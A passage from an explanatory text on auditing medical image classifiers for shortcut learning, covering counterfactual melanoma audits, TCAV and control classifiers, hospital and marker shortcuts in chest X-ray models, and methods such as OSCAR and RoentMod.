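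The audit of the five classifiers would probably have missed the ink. DeGrave acknowledges that it provides little information about features that are rare in the examined images, such as sutures, and a generator trained on very few images with ink is unlikely to draw it. The ink study could not have found skin grooves or pink tints, because nobody had thought to test for them. An auditor with the resources should do both, starting with the direct tests, which take less work and produce clearer numbers.

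### Why the readers had to be dermatologists

DeGrave and colleagues tried three kinds of heat map, including Grad-CAM, and learned only that a classifier might be focusing on the lesion. Heat maps show only locations, so they can't separate features that occupy the same pixels, such as a lesion's darkness, its number of colours and a blue-white veil. They also can't single out a pink tint, because it covers the entire image.

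The altered images do show such differences, but someone has to recognise them. A person without medical training might report a cloudy blue patch, while a dermatologist recognises a blue-white veil and knows that it is a sign of melanoma. Sharing a term lets auditors count the same observation across hundreds of pairs, and medical knowledge helps them judge whether the classifier should be using the feature. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang and Cole-Lewis, 2024) describes a similar framework at Google, in which a panel of experts from several disciplines interprets the generated images.

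The dermatologists' freedom to add terms also mattered. Dreyer and colleagues compared neurons with lists of valid and spurious concepts that they had written beforehand. A list based on textbook signs of melanoma and familiar artefacts would probably not have included the grooves in the surrounding skin. DeGrave also considered concept vectors but rejected them because of doubts that a single direction in the activations represents each concept well.

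Specialists in dermoscopy may look for the patterns they were taught and overlook others. Some classifiers also use features that medicine has no word for. For example, networks can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which ophthalmologists find very difficult, and later attempts to explain this in human terms have only partly succeeded. The generator also limits which features the audit can reveal. Models of its type rarely make large geometric changes, so they may seldom enlarge a lesion even if the classifier relies on size. Diameter is one of the five criteria in the ABCDE rule, but its near absence from the results is weak evidence that the classifiers ignore it.

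### Does an altered image have to be realistic?

Many researchers want counterfactual images to be clinically realistic. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals* (Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues, 2025) includes realism in its definition of a counterfactual, along with small changes and high confidence in the new label. The study used photographs of the back of the eye and classifiers for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina's blood vessels.

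Their generator is a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into an image by removing a little noise at a time. To alter a photograph, the program adds noise up to the halfway point and then removes it step by step, each time nudging the image towards the desired label and penalising distance from the original. Experts could not reliably pick out the generated photograph among real ones, and they classified generated photographs as accurately as real ones. With another type of scan, a cross-section of the retina, the experts identified the generated images more often than chance.

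*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* argues that counterfactuals used for auditing need not be realistic, because an auditor wants to understand the classifier's decision rather than the disease. If a small change that looks nothing like a tumour switches the classifier's output from "healthy" to "diseased", an audit should expose that fault, and a generator required to produce a convincing tumour may hide it.

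The method in that paper uses no generator. For every image that the classifier labels diseased, it first finds a minimal set of pixels that is enough to produce that label when the program masks everything else. To alter a healthy image, it then proceeds as follows:

1. Find the most similar diseased image and take the pixel values from its minimal set.
2. Choose a small rectangle in the healthy image.
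3. Move the pixels in the rectangle gradually towards those values, checking the classifier's output each time.
4. If the label doesn't change, try a larger rectangle.
5. Once it changes, smooth the edges.

The researchers tested the method on 560 brain scans and 277 skin images. Within fixed limits on how different the altered image could look, it changed the label for 85% of the brain scans and 67% of the skin images. At these limits it did better than a GAN and a diffusion model, which made much larger changes. On the skin images, the GAN and diffusion model succeeded more often when the limits were looser, but sometimes by replacing the entire lesion.

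The red-dot experiment supports part of the case against realism. When a discriminator pushed the generator to make images that resembled real melanoma pictures, the generator altered a dot that the classifier had never used. The retinal study has a related weakness as an audit. To get changes that a person can see, Ilanchezian and colleagues combined the classifier's gradients with those of a second, adversarially robust classifier. The resulting images are more meaningful to a doctor, but some of what they show may come from the second classifier. This matters little for teaching students and patients, the uses the researchers propose, but it matters a great deal when deciding whether to approve the first classifier.

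But giving up realism altogether creates another problem. Tiny, meaningless changes can flip the label in most ordinary networks, including those that rely on valid features. If a grey rectangle turns "no tumour" into "tumour", the classifier is sensitive to that change, but it may not use a shortcut in practice. To interpret the 85%, an auditor would need to know how often the method succeeds on a sound classifier, and the paper doesn't compare sound classifiers with faulty ones. A dermatologist would also struggle to name what changed inside the rectangle. The method is also open to outside influence, because masking most of an image produces pictures unlike any the classifier has seen, and someone has to choose the shape of the patch and the measure of similarity.

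The two sides mean different things by realism. An altered image can look like a convincing case of the disease, or merely like a picture the classifier might receive in use. Surgical ink on a mole and a pink tint are both realistic in the second sense, though neither has anything to do with disease. The second sense is the useful one for an audit because it allows changes that expose shortcuts, excludes changes that no camera would produce, and leaves the dermatologists with pictures they can describe. The discriminator in the skin audit is meant to enforce roughly this standard.

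Clinically convincing images can hide a shortcut. Suppose a classifier's melanoma output rises by 0.4 when a ruler is present and by 0.1 when there is a blue-white veil. If the output for an image of a mole is 0.3, adding a ruler alone is enough to pass a threshold of 0.5. A generator that also has to make the mole look like a real melanoma would add the veil too, and a dermatologist might then attribute the change in output to the veil.

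So far, the evidence on both sides is about the images, not the audits. Ilanchezian and colleagues tested whether experts found the pictures realistic and medically meaningful. The 2026 paper measured how small the changes were and left testing whether clinicians can use them to future work. The skin audit did produce a list of attributes, but apart from colour, nobody knows how much of the list is right or what is missing, and finding out requires control classifiers.

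## Testing the audit itself on melanoma classifiers

In the preprint *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) used control classifiers to test their audit of melanoma classifiers. They trained each control to detect one known concept and checked whether the audit could identify it. The audit did not involve dermatologists.

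### An image generator with seven settings

The audit uses a diffusion model trained on dermoscopic images from the ISIC 2020 collection. The model takes seven numbers between 0 and 1, one for each item of the 7-point checklist that dermatologists use for suspicious moles:

- pigment network;
- blue-whitish veil;
- vascular structures (visible blood vessels);
- pigmentation (dark blotches);
- streaks;
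- dots and globules;
- regression structures (areas where the lesion has faded or scarred).

ISIC 2020 has no expert labels for these items, so a labelling model estimated them for every training image.

To audit a classifier, the program keeps the random starting noise and six of the settings fixed, moves the seventh from 0 to 1 in steps, and records the melanoma logit for each image. A setting's effect is the logit at 1 minus the logit at 0, averaged over many starting noises. The researchers repeated each sweep with four profiles for the other six settings. Two profiles used values from real benign and melanoma images, and the other two exaggerated those classes. The main results come from the realistic profiles, with 64 starting noises each.

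The generator's colours needed correcting first. About 80% of its images had colours outside the range that covers 99% of real images, because the average of the starting noise largely determined the final colour. Adjusting that average reduced the share to between 6.6% and 13.3%. The correction was important because changing only the colour moved the melanoma classifiers' logits by 0.84 to 2.49 on average.

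The researchers could not correct a second fault. A separately trained evaluator measured each setting's effect on the images. Only four of the seven settings (pigment network, vascular structures, pigmentation and regression structures) raised their own concept more than any other setting did, and even these four changed other concepts.

### The rival method, TCAV

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which turns a concept vector into one score for a whole class. For each image x in the class, it computes a sensitivity:

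S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

Here a(x) is the list of activations at one layer, h is the logit as a function of those activations, and v is the concept vector. The TCAV score is the share of images for which S(x) is positive. A score near 1 means moving towards the concept raises the logit for almost every image, and a score of 0.5 means the concept has no consistent influence.

In an invented example, a layer has two activations and the vector for "streaks" is (0.6, 0.8). Four melanoma images have gradients (2, −1), (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (−1, 0.5), so their sensitivities are 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and −0.2. Three of the four are positive, so the score is 0.75.

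TCAV needs no image generator, but its score depends only on the sign of each image's sensitivity, not its size. In the last layers of some convolutional networks, the gradient is the same for every image, so all the sensitivities have the same sign and the score must be 0 or 1. Suppose the gradient is (1, −0.7). With the concept vector v = (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is 0.04 and the score is 1. If other example images had given the almost identical vector (0.57, 0.82), the sensitivity would be −0.004 and the score 0.

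*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) reports that different random comparison images give different scores for the same network and concept. In *α-TCAV* (2026), Schnoor, Said and colleagues show that collecting more images doesn't always reduce this variation, because the vector stabilizes but the vote on a neutral concept stays nearly random. They replace each vote with Φ(S/τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and τ is the uncertainty in S that comes from the choice of example images. If τ were 0.05, the two scores above would be 0.79 and 0.47 instead of 1 and 0.

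Kim and colleagues guard against meaningless vectors by training the vector many times, typically 500, with new random images, and testing whether the average score differs from 0.5. This catches unstable vectors, but a vector can be stable and still represent the wrong thing. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) applied TCAV to a melanoma classifier and got scores that looked sensible, with atypical structures raising the melanoma output in most layers. However, the vectors for opposite concepts, such as regular and irregular vascular structures, were often the most similar to each other. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that the vectors didn't represent the concepts they were named after and that nobody could interpret the scores. An auditor who checked only whether the results were plausible and significant would probably have accepted them.

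### The first controls fail

Before the first run, Rahman and colleagues wrote the audit's pass criteria into their code. Two classifiers served as positive controls, one trained to detect pigmentation and the other the blue-whitish veil. For each, the feature it was trained to detect had to show the largest positive and significant effect in at least three of the four profiles. The largest effect for a classifier trained on shuffled melanoma labels had to stay below a quarter of the median for the real melanoma classifiers.

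The pigmentation control passed in all four profiles, but the veil control failed in all of them, so the audit was not valid by its own rule.

The researchers traced the failure to the control, a classifier they had trained to separate the quarter of images with the highest veil estimates from the quarter with the lowest. The veil is rare, and only 41 of 33,126 images had an estimate of 0.5 or more, so most of the "high" group had practically no veil. The two groups differed by 0.33 standard deviations (SD) in veil but by 1.22 SD in vascular structures. The vascular and pigmentation settings each raised the classifier's logit by 4.9 and the veil setting by only 1.2, so it had apparently learned the larger differences. The veil setting was also one of the three that controlled their own concept poorly, so even a sound control might have failed.

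TCAV passed this faulty control. Its example images of the veil came from the same estimates as the control's labels, so both contained the same mixture of concepts.

### Matched controls

The researchers then built better controls for the four concepts with usable settings. They paired each image that had a high value for the target concept with one that had a low value, the same melanoma label and nearly the same values for the other six concepts. Within these pairs, the target differed by 2.14 to 4.17 SD and the other concepts by at most 0.158 SD. For each concept they trained three convolutional networks and one vision transformer, and the audit recovered the target in all 16 models.

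This test was partly circular, because one labelling model had supplied both the controls' labels and the generator's settings. If that model mistook hairs for pigment network, the generator would draw hairs, the control would detect hairs, and the audit would pass. The researchers therefore built a second set of controls with labels from the separate evaluator. For regression structures they found only 37 training pairs, fewer than the minimum of 50 they had set, so they counted the concept as not passed. The audit recovered the target in all 12 controls for the other three concepts.

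| Method | Controls with the labelling model's labels | Controls with the evaluator's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Audit with seven settings | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 |
| TCAV, the researchers' version | 11 of 16 | Not tested |
| TCAV, standard software library | 0 of 3 | Not tested |
| Statistical fit on real images | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 (circular) |

Rahman and colleagues attribute TCAV's weaker result partly to the constant gradients in the last layers of convolutional networks. That explanation doesn't fit the failures in their own version very well, because the constant gradients occur only in the convolutional networks, yet TCAV recovered the target in 11 of the 12 convolutional controls and in none of the four vision transformers. They suggest that another kind of concept vector might do better. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) computes the vector as the difference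 between the average activations with and without the concept. In tests with planted concepts, this vector was closer to the true direction than the usual one, which comes from a linear classifier. It wouldn't prevent scores of exactly 0 or 1 where the gradient is constant.

The statistical fit in the last row of the table predicts a classifier's logit on real images from the evaluator's seven concept scores and the image's colour. It recovered every target in the matched controls but disagreed with the audit about the melanoma classifiers. In the fit, vascular structures had the largest effect and regression structures lowered the output, whereas in the audit, pigmentation had the largest effect and regression structures raised the output. Such a fit is least reliable when concepts occur together, as they do in real skin images, and matching removes most of that overlap. Passing these controls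 therefore doesn't show that a method works on a classifier trained on ordinary data.

### Classifiers that learned from shuffled labels

The classifier with shuffled labels passed its part of the rule when effects were measured in raw logits, but failed once they were scaled by how much each classifier's logits varied. Its largest effect was 0.091 logits, compared with a median of 3.99 for the melanoma classifiers, a ratio of 0.023. But its logits hardly varied for any image. Their SD on real images was 0.12, compared with 2.1 to 3.4 for the melanoma classifiers. Dividing each classifier's effects by that SD raised the ratio to 0.47, above the limit of 0.25.

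They trained 17 more classifiers on shuffled labels and used all 18 as null classifiers, which show how large an effect can be when a network could not have learned what melanoma looks like. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) had earlier described training networks on shuffled labels to see whether their heat maps would differ from those of properly trained networks.

The null classifiers also produced positive, significant effects in 13% of the tests across all settings and profiles. Each test checks whether one network's logit moves consistently over a set of generated images, which may happen with any network that reacts to images at all. Eleven of the 18 null classifiers responded most strongly to pigmentation, and four would have passed the rule for a pigmentation control. If four control classifiers each passed by accident at that rate, independently of each other, at least three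 would pass about 4% of the time.

A stricter measure separates the controls from the null classifiers better:

margin = (effect of the target setting − largest effect of any other setting) / SD of the classifier's logits

For a hypothetical control with a target effect of 6, a next-largest effect of 2 and an SD of 4, the margin is (6 − 2)/4 = 1. All eight controls for pigment network, all eight for vascular structures and seven of the eight for pigmentation had larger margins than any null classifier had for the same target. For regression structures the margins were between −0.06 and 0.04, so those four passes mean little. The researchers devised this measure after seeing the results, and it still needs to be tested on new controls.

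### The result that survived

The table shows the average effects in the first six melanoma classifiers, with the 95th percentile of the null classifiers for comparison.

| Setting | Change in logit | Change divided by SD of logits | Null classifiers, 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigmentation | +2.77 | 1.01 | 0.88 |
| Regression structures | +2.17 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| Vascular structures | +0.29 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

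Pigment network had almost no average effect (+0.05 logits) and did not exceed the null level.

The melanoma classifiers responded to pigmentation about four times as strongly as the null classifiers did on average (0.23). The comparison with the null classifiers' 95th percentile is less reassuring, because at least one null classifier reached 0.88.

The researchers then trained nine more classifiers on ISIC 2020 and six on another collection, HAM10000. Raising the pigmentation setting increased the melanoma logit in all 15 ISIC classifiers, by 3.12 on average, and in all six HAM10000 classifiers, by 4.01. An increase of 3.12 would raise a melanoma probability from 10% to about 72%. The effect of regression structures did not replicate in the HAM10000 classifiers, where the average increase was only 0.53 and only one classifier showed a clear increase.

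### Was it really the pigmentation?

According to the evaluator, moving the pigmentation setting from 0 to 1 raised pigmentation by 3.2 SD and the blue-whitish veil by 7.2 SD. Suppose a classifier ignores pigmentation and adds 0.5 to its logit for each SD of veil. The same move would raise the classifier's logit by 0.5 × 7.2 = 3.6, and an auditor would wrongly report that the classifier relies on pigmentation.

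A setting can also hide a real dependency. The vascular setting lowered pigment network by 1.1 SD. Suppose it also raises vascular structures by 2 SD, and a classifier's logit rises by 0.5 for each SD of vascular structures and by 0.9 for each SD of pigment network. The logit then changes by only 0.5 × 2 − 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.01, and the auditor would wrongly report that the classifier doesn't use blood vessels.

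Rahman and colleagues estimated how much each measured change contributed to the logit. In the first six melanoma classifiers, the veil accounted for only 3% to 18% of the pigmentation setting's effect. The change in pigmentation contributed 0.38 to 1.38 logits, and the change in overall colour about as much. In the 31 image sequences where pigmentation changed more than any other concept, the logit still rose by about 2 on average. For the vascular setting, they found cancellation like that in the second example. The increase in vascular structures added 0.40 to 1.25 logits, while drops in other concepts subtracted 0.12 to 0.77.

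This makes the veil an unlikely explanation for the pigmentation result, but the measured changes explained only 10% to 29% of the variation in the logits. The rest may come from unmeasured features.

The concept names are uncertain too. No dermatologist checked the generated images, which are only 128 × 128 pixels and may lose fine structures. The labelling model and the evaluator were trained on the same expert-labelled collection, Derm7pt, so they may share its errors. On images from another hospital, the evaluator was barely better than chance at telling atypical pigment networks from typical ones (an AUC of 0.58, where guessing gives 0.5). The HAM10000 classifiers were new, but the researchers tested them with the same generator, so a fault in the generator could have affected the results for both groups of classifiers.

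### What an auditor should ask for

An auditor who receives an explanation as evidence should ask for results on control classifiers with known answers. Tests with planted artificial signals are a start, but they don't show whether a method can recognise a pigment network. The controls should have the same type of architecture as the product under review, since TCAV did well on convolutional networks and failed on every transformer. Someone should check the control images with a second set of labels, because the veil control looked sound until the researchers compared its groups on the other concepts.

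The number of independent controls matters more than the total. A method that passes 16 independent tests could have a true failure rate as high as 17% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). But the four matched controls for each concept shared their training pairs, so Rahman and colleagues count the four concepts rather than the 16 classifiers. With four independent passes, the upper limit is 53%.

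The auditor should also see the same analysis on null classifiers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for this throughout interpretability research, and takes its name from a brain-scanning study that found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish. With B null models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1). For 18 null classifiers this is 0.053, so Rahman and colleagues could not have reached the usual threshold of 0.05 however strong the effect. An auditor testing four concepts and dividing that threshold by four would need at least 79 null classifiers. Training that many networks takes a lot of compute, but some null models can be made without retraining, for example by copying the classifier and replacing the weights in one block with random numbers.

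The rules for passing should exist before anyone runs the test. Suppose a worthless audit has a 10% chance of passing any one set of controls. A company that tries five sets and reports the best has a 41% chance of reporting a pass. Rahman and colleagues wrote the rule for their matched controls after the first rule had failed, but they reported the failure, and an auditor should insist that companies report theirs. For later rules they printed a digital fingerprint, a code that changes if anyone alters the text. They acknowledge that a fingerprint doesn't prove when someone wrote a rule. Sending the rules to the auditor before the run would solve that problem.

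Finally, the conclusion should claim no more than the test measured. These results support the claim that raising the generator's pigmentation setting raised the melanoma output of 21 classifiers, but they don't yet show that the classifiers diagnose melanoma from irregular blotches.

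## Measuring shortcut reliance in chest X-ray classifiers

Real data contain close counterparts to the invented hospital whose metal markers gave away pneumonia. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from American hospitals and found that networks could identify which hospital an X-ray came from almost perfectly. Some hospitals have far more pneumonia than others, so recognising the hospital is a powerful shortcut for predicting the disease.

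### Pneumonia classifiers that recognised the hospital

The 158,323 X-rays came from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% in each of the other two collections. The researchers measured AUC, which here is the chance that a sick patient's X-ray scores higher than a healthy patient's.

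A rule that ignored the images and scored every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient had an AUC of 0.861 on the two collections combined. In about 73% of the possible pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, the sick patient is from Mount Sinai and the healthy one is from the NIH, and the rule ranks all of these pairs correctly. In another 25%, both patients are from the same hospital and get the same score, so each pair counts as half.

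The table shows the AUC of the trained networks on new images.

| Training images | Mount Sinai | NIH | Both together | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | – | 0.756 |
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | – | 0.725 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Within each hospital, the third network did about as well as the network trained there alone, so most of its advantage on the combined images, where it scored 0.931, came from telling the hospitals apart. A separate network identified the hospital correctly for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images.

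To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the network did equally well on new images from those hospitals and on images from Indiana. When one hospital's rate was roughly ten times the other's, the network did better on new images from the two hospitals but not on those from Indiana.

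The researchers also made heat maps for the network that identified the hospital. Laterality markers, the letters that show which side is left or right, were especially influential, but many other areas of the image also helped identify it. These maps show which features could reveal the hospital, but not which of them the pneumonia networks used.

### COVID-19 classifiers and their markers

In 2020 several research groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, noticed that many of these networks were trained on positive images from one source and negative images from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly.

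One group of networks was trained on 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. These networks did very well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on images from Spanish hospitals. Networks trained on the Spanish images, where the positives and negatives came from the same region, also did well on held-out Spanish images but poorly on the first collection.

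Heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted laterality markers, and also arrows drawn on images for publication. They also highlighted the image edges and the outline of the heart, which probably reflected how the patients stood or lay. The researchers then trained image generators to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The generators changed the cloudiness of the lungs, as the disease does, but they also changed the markers and image borders.

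The generators had learned the differences between the two collections, so they could also alter features that the classifiers ignored, as the original technique did with the red dot in the skin audit. The classifiers gave the altered images the opposite label, so at least some of the changes affected their outputs. To find out which, DeGrave and colleagues edited the X-rays by hand. Swapping the laterality markers of a positive and a negative image moved the classifiers' outputs in the expected directions, and by significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image raised the predicted odds of COVID-19.

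### OSCAR: from heat maps to a hypothesis test

An auditor can't easily turn "the heat maps often highlight the markers" into a pass or a fail. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, propose a method called OSCAR that produces a number. It measures whether a classifier looks at the same regions as a network trained to recognise a suspected attribute, such as the patient's sex. It compares three networks:

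- the suspect model, which is the classifier under audit;
- the balanced model, which learns the same task from images where sex does not predict the label;
- the sex model, which learns to recognise sex from those balanced images.

The chest X-ray experiment tested models on detecting pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs, in images from CheXpert, a Stanford collection. The researchers planted a shortcut in the suspect model's training data by linking effusion to the patient's sex. Of 10,000 images, 4,975 showed women with an effusion, 4,975 showed men without one, and only 25 showed each of the other two combinations. The balanced model's training data had 2,500 images of each combination.

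The comparison then has five steps:

1. Compute a heat map for every test image with each of the three models.
2. Divide all the maps into the same regions and average the heat in each region.
3. Rank the regions within each image, with 1 for the hottest.
4. Take each region's median rank over all the images, which gives one ranking per model.
5. Calculate how closely the suspect model's ranking follows the sex model's, after allowing for what both share with the balanced model.

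The last step uses a partial correlation. If r_MS is the correlation between the suspect and sex models' rankings, and r_MB and r_SB are their correlations with the balanced model's ranking, then

partial correlation = (r_MS − r_MB × r_SB) / √((1 − r_MB²)(1 − r_SB²))

An invented example has five regions.

| Region | Balanced model | Sex model | Suspect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung bases | 1 | 3 | 2 |
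| Upper lungs | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Heart | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Breast shadow | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Shoulders | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Here r_MS is 0.9, r_MB is 0.3 and r_SB is 0.1, so the partial correlation is 0.87/0.949, or 0.92. The suspect model focuses on much the same regions as the sex model, and their similarity to the balanced model doesn't explain the overlap. The adjustment matters because two models may agree simply by both focusing on the chest. If r_MS were 0.7 but r_MB and r_SB were 0.9 and 0.8, the partial correlation would be −0.08.

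For the CheXpert models with the planted shortcut, the partial correlation was 0.90 to 0.92 with ResNet50 networks and 0.76 to 0.80 with InceptionV3 networks, depending on how the researchers divided the images. They then trained more models, increasing the share of training images that broke the pattern. By the time that share reached 40%, the partial correlation had fallen to around zero. The ordinary correlation between the suspect and sex models hardly changed, so it would have been a poor measure of the shortcut.

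To get a p-value, the program shuffles the regions 10,000 times and counts how often the shuffled data give a correlation at least as strong as the observed one. If the p-value is below 0.05, the auditor rejects the hypothesis that the two models have nothing in common beyond the balanced model. The program also resamples the test images to compute a 95% confidence interval.

The p-value probably overstates the evidence, because shuffling treats the image regions as independent when they aren't. The heat maps came from Grad-CAM, and for images of this size ResNet50's last grid has only 7 × 7 cells. One of the ways the researchers divided each image produced 256 regions, so all 256 values came from 49 numbers. As in the melanoma audit, an auditor would also need scores for sound classifiers, and the models trained with 40% counterexamples are only a first step towards getting them.

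OSCAR also needs sex labels, roughly aligned images and enough balanced data to train two more networks. An auditor who has these could instead measure accuracy for each combination of sex and diagnosis. In the worst group, the ResNet50 suspect model classified only 25.9% of the images correctly, which is enough to reject it.

OSCAR adds location by splitting the partial correlation into a contribution from each region. A developer can use the resulting map to weaken the network's response to regions linked to sex. On CheXpert, this raised ResNet50's worst-group accuracy to 30.3% but lowered InceptionV3's from 34.6% to 33.4%. On photographs of faces, where the task was to classify hair colour and the suspect attribute was gender, it worked much better, raising ResNet50's worst-group accuracy from 20.8% to 74.8%.

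### Several patterns within one model

One ranking for a whole dataset can hide differences between images. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, therefore compare the three models' rankings separately for each image. The comparison produces a shortcut map, which shows where the suspect model agrees with the sex model, and a task map, which shows where it agrees with the balanced model. The program then describes each pair of maps as a mixture of eight recurring patterns, which the researchers call shortcut groups.

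On CheXpert, the shortcut maps mostly highlighted the breast shadow or areas below the lungs, while the task maps highlighted the lungs. The groups also helped find errors. The researchers measured each group's error rate on half of the test images and used it to rank the other half by risk. The 20% of images ranked riskiest contained well over 20% of the errors, so a person checking images by hand could start with those.

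The researchers masked 12.5% of each image to test whether the masked regions affected the output. The table gives the changes on CheXpert in percentage points. The gap is the difference between the highest and lowest accuracy across combinations of sex and diagnosis, so a negative change in the gap is an improvement.

| Masked regions | ResNet50, gap | ResNet50, accuracy | Vision transformer, gap | Vision transformer, accuracy |
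|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut regions | −5.9 | +0.5 | −7.3 | +1.1 |
| Task regions | +5.4 | −4.0 | +21.4 | −11.3 |
| Random regions | −5.7 | −1.5 | +23.2 | −6.5 |

The choice of regions to mask clearly mattered for the vision transformer. But for ResNet50, masking random regions narrowed the gap almost as much as masking the shortcut regions, so the result provides little evidence about whether the map was right.

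Weakening shortcut regions and strengthening task regions inside the network also had mixed results. It cut the vision transformer's gap from 36.9 to 24.1 points, and to 16.6 after four more rounds, but barely changed ResNet50's gap. Training on balanced data left gaps of 10 to 12 points.

The maps need careful reading because a region also counts as a shortcut region when both models rely on it less than expected. In the invented example above, the shoulders supply 29% of the agreement between the suspect and sex models, although they rank last in both. All eight groups concern the same attribute, the patient's sex, so they show different places where one suspected shortcut may act. A second shortcut, such as a hospital marker, would need its own labels and comparison.

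### Present in the network, or used by it?

A network can contain information that it doesn't use. Suppose a network computes its logit for effusion as 2a₁ − 1 and also has an activation a₂ that is high for men and low for women. Anyone with access to a₂ can read off the patient's sex, but changing a₂ has no effect on the logit.

In the OSCAR experiments, Achara and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict sex from each model's activations just before the output. Its AUC was 0.924 for the ResNet50 suspect model and 0.909 for the balanced one. An auditor who rejected every model that encodes sex would reject both, although the balanced model was much more accurate for the worst group.

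A test can also miss a shortcut that a model relies on. When the researchers removed the direction that encoded sex, the suspect model's outputs hardly changed. They conclude that the model's reliance on sex was spread over many activations, so removing one direction was not enough to eliminate it. An auditor who had used only this test might have cleared a model with a serious fault.

In 2023, Brown and colleagues proposed shortcut testing, which checks whether a model treats groups less fairly the more strongly it encodes an attribute. For example, an auditor might have three versions of a classifier from which age can be predicted with AUCs of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60. If the accuracy gap between older and younger patients shrinks from 12 points to 7 and then 3, the encoded age is probably contributing to the gap. If the gap is 5 points in all three versions, the classifier encodes age, but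 this doesn't explain the gap. According to Achara and colleagues, Brown's group found that clinical models often encode age or sex, but that this doesn't always make their predictions unfair.

Shortcut testing requires the tester to specify an attribute and measures that attribute's effect on fairness, so it could miss a shortcut that causes errors equally often in every group. It also requires training multiple versions of the classifier, which is easier for a developer than for an outside auditor.

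Software that only inspects activations is more convenient but gives weaker evidence of shortcut reliance. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) combines many detectors and counts how many flag a shortcut. Three of the detectors flagged one every time on artificial data that contained none. Requiring at least seven of 12 detectors to agree removed these false alarms. On CheXpert, six to eight of 13 detectors flagged sex in each of seven networks. When the researchers left out the three faulty detectors, only three to five of the remaining ten did. Most of these detectors measure what the activations contain, so even complete agreement wouldn't prove that sex affects a diagnosis.

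### RoentMod: adding a disease and watching the other outputs

Editing the X-ray is a direct test of how the classifier's output changes. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) built an editor that adds a finding to a real X-ray from a short text, such as "right upper lobe mass", while keeping the rest of the patient's anatomy. It combines an existing chest X-ray generator with an existing image-editing program, with no further training.

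Two radiologists checked 800 edited images and judged about 93% of them realistic. For six of the eight findings, the editor added the finding described in the text in 89% to 99% of cases. It did worse with emphysema and lung nodules, so the researchers left these two out of the later tests.

They then used the editor on classifiers that report several findings at once. For each patient, they started with an X-ray that showed no disease, made six versions with one finding added to each, and recorded how every output changed. Adding only a lung mass should leave the output for hernia about the same. But in all four classifiers tested, adding one finding changed the outputs for all the others. In Ark+, the classifier with the weakest effects, adding a lung mass raised the other outputs by 20 to 58 percentiles. Cooke and colleagues conclude that the classifiers treat signs of any disease as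 evidence for every disease.

The editor makes some of these results hard to interpret. It often enlarged the heart when the text didn't specify it, in 35% to 50% of images for most findings and in 92% when the text specified oedema (fluid in the lungs). A classifier that reported an enlarged heart in those images was correct. Reporting medians reduces this problem, because for most findings the typical edited image had a normal heart. But the editor may also leave traces that radiologists can't see, and a classifier could respond to those. Running the X-rays through the same editor without adding disease would help measure that effect.

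The researchers also trained a new classifier on real NIH X-rays and edited ones. The table compares its AUC with that of an existing classifier trained only on real NIH images. CheXpert and PadChest, a Spanish collection, are external test sets.

| Finding | NIH | CheXpert | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.907 → 0.950 | 0.734 → 0.798 | 0.890 → 0.907 |
| Oedema | 0.766 → 0.901 | 0.702 → 0.762 | 0.762 → 0.796 |
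| Pleural effusion | 0.862 → 0.909 | 0.822 → 0.851 | 0.832 → 0.847 |
| Pneumonia | 0.678 → 0.746 | 0.525 → 0.549 | 0.664 → 0.675 |
| Hernia | 0.820 → 0.922 | No labels | 0.784 → 0.898 |
| Lung mass | 0.810 → 0.854 | 0.565 → 0.578 | 0.841 → 0.833 |

The new classifier's outputs also changed much less when the editor added an unrelated finding. But the classifier now tended to miss a second disease when one was already present, because every edited training image had exactly one added finding. A developer could fix this by adding several findings to some training images.

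The better AUCs don't show that removing the shortcut caused the improvement. Only about 0.2% of the NIH images show a hernia, so the edited images supplied many more examples of a rare condition. The two classifiers may also differ in other aspects of their training. The pneumonia result on CheXpert warns auditors that a classifier can rely less on a shortcut and still be barely better than guessing.

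### Is external validation enough?

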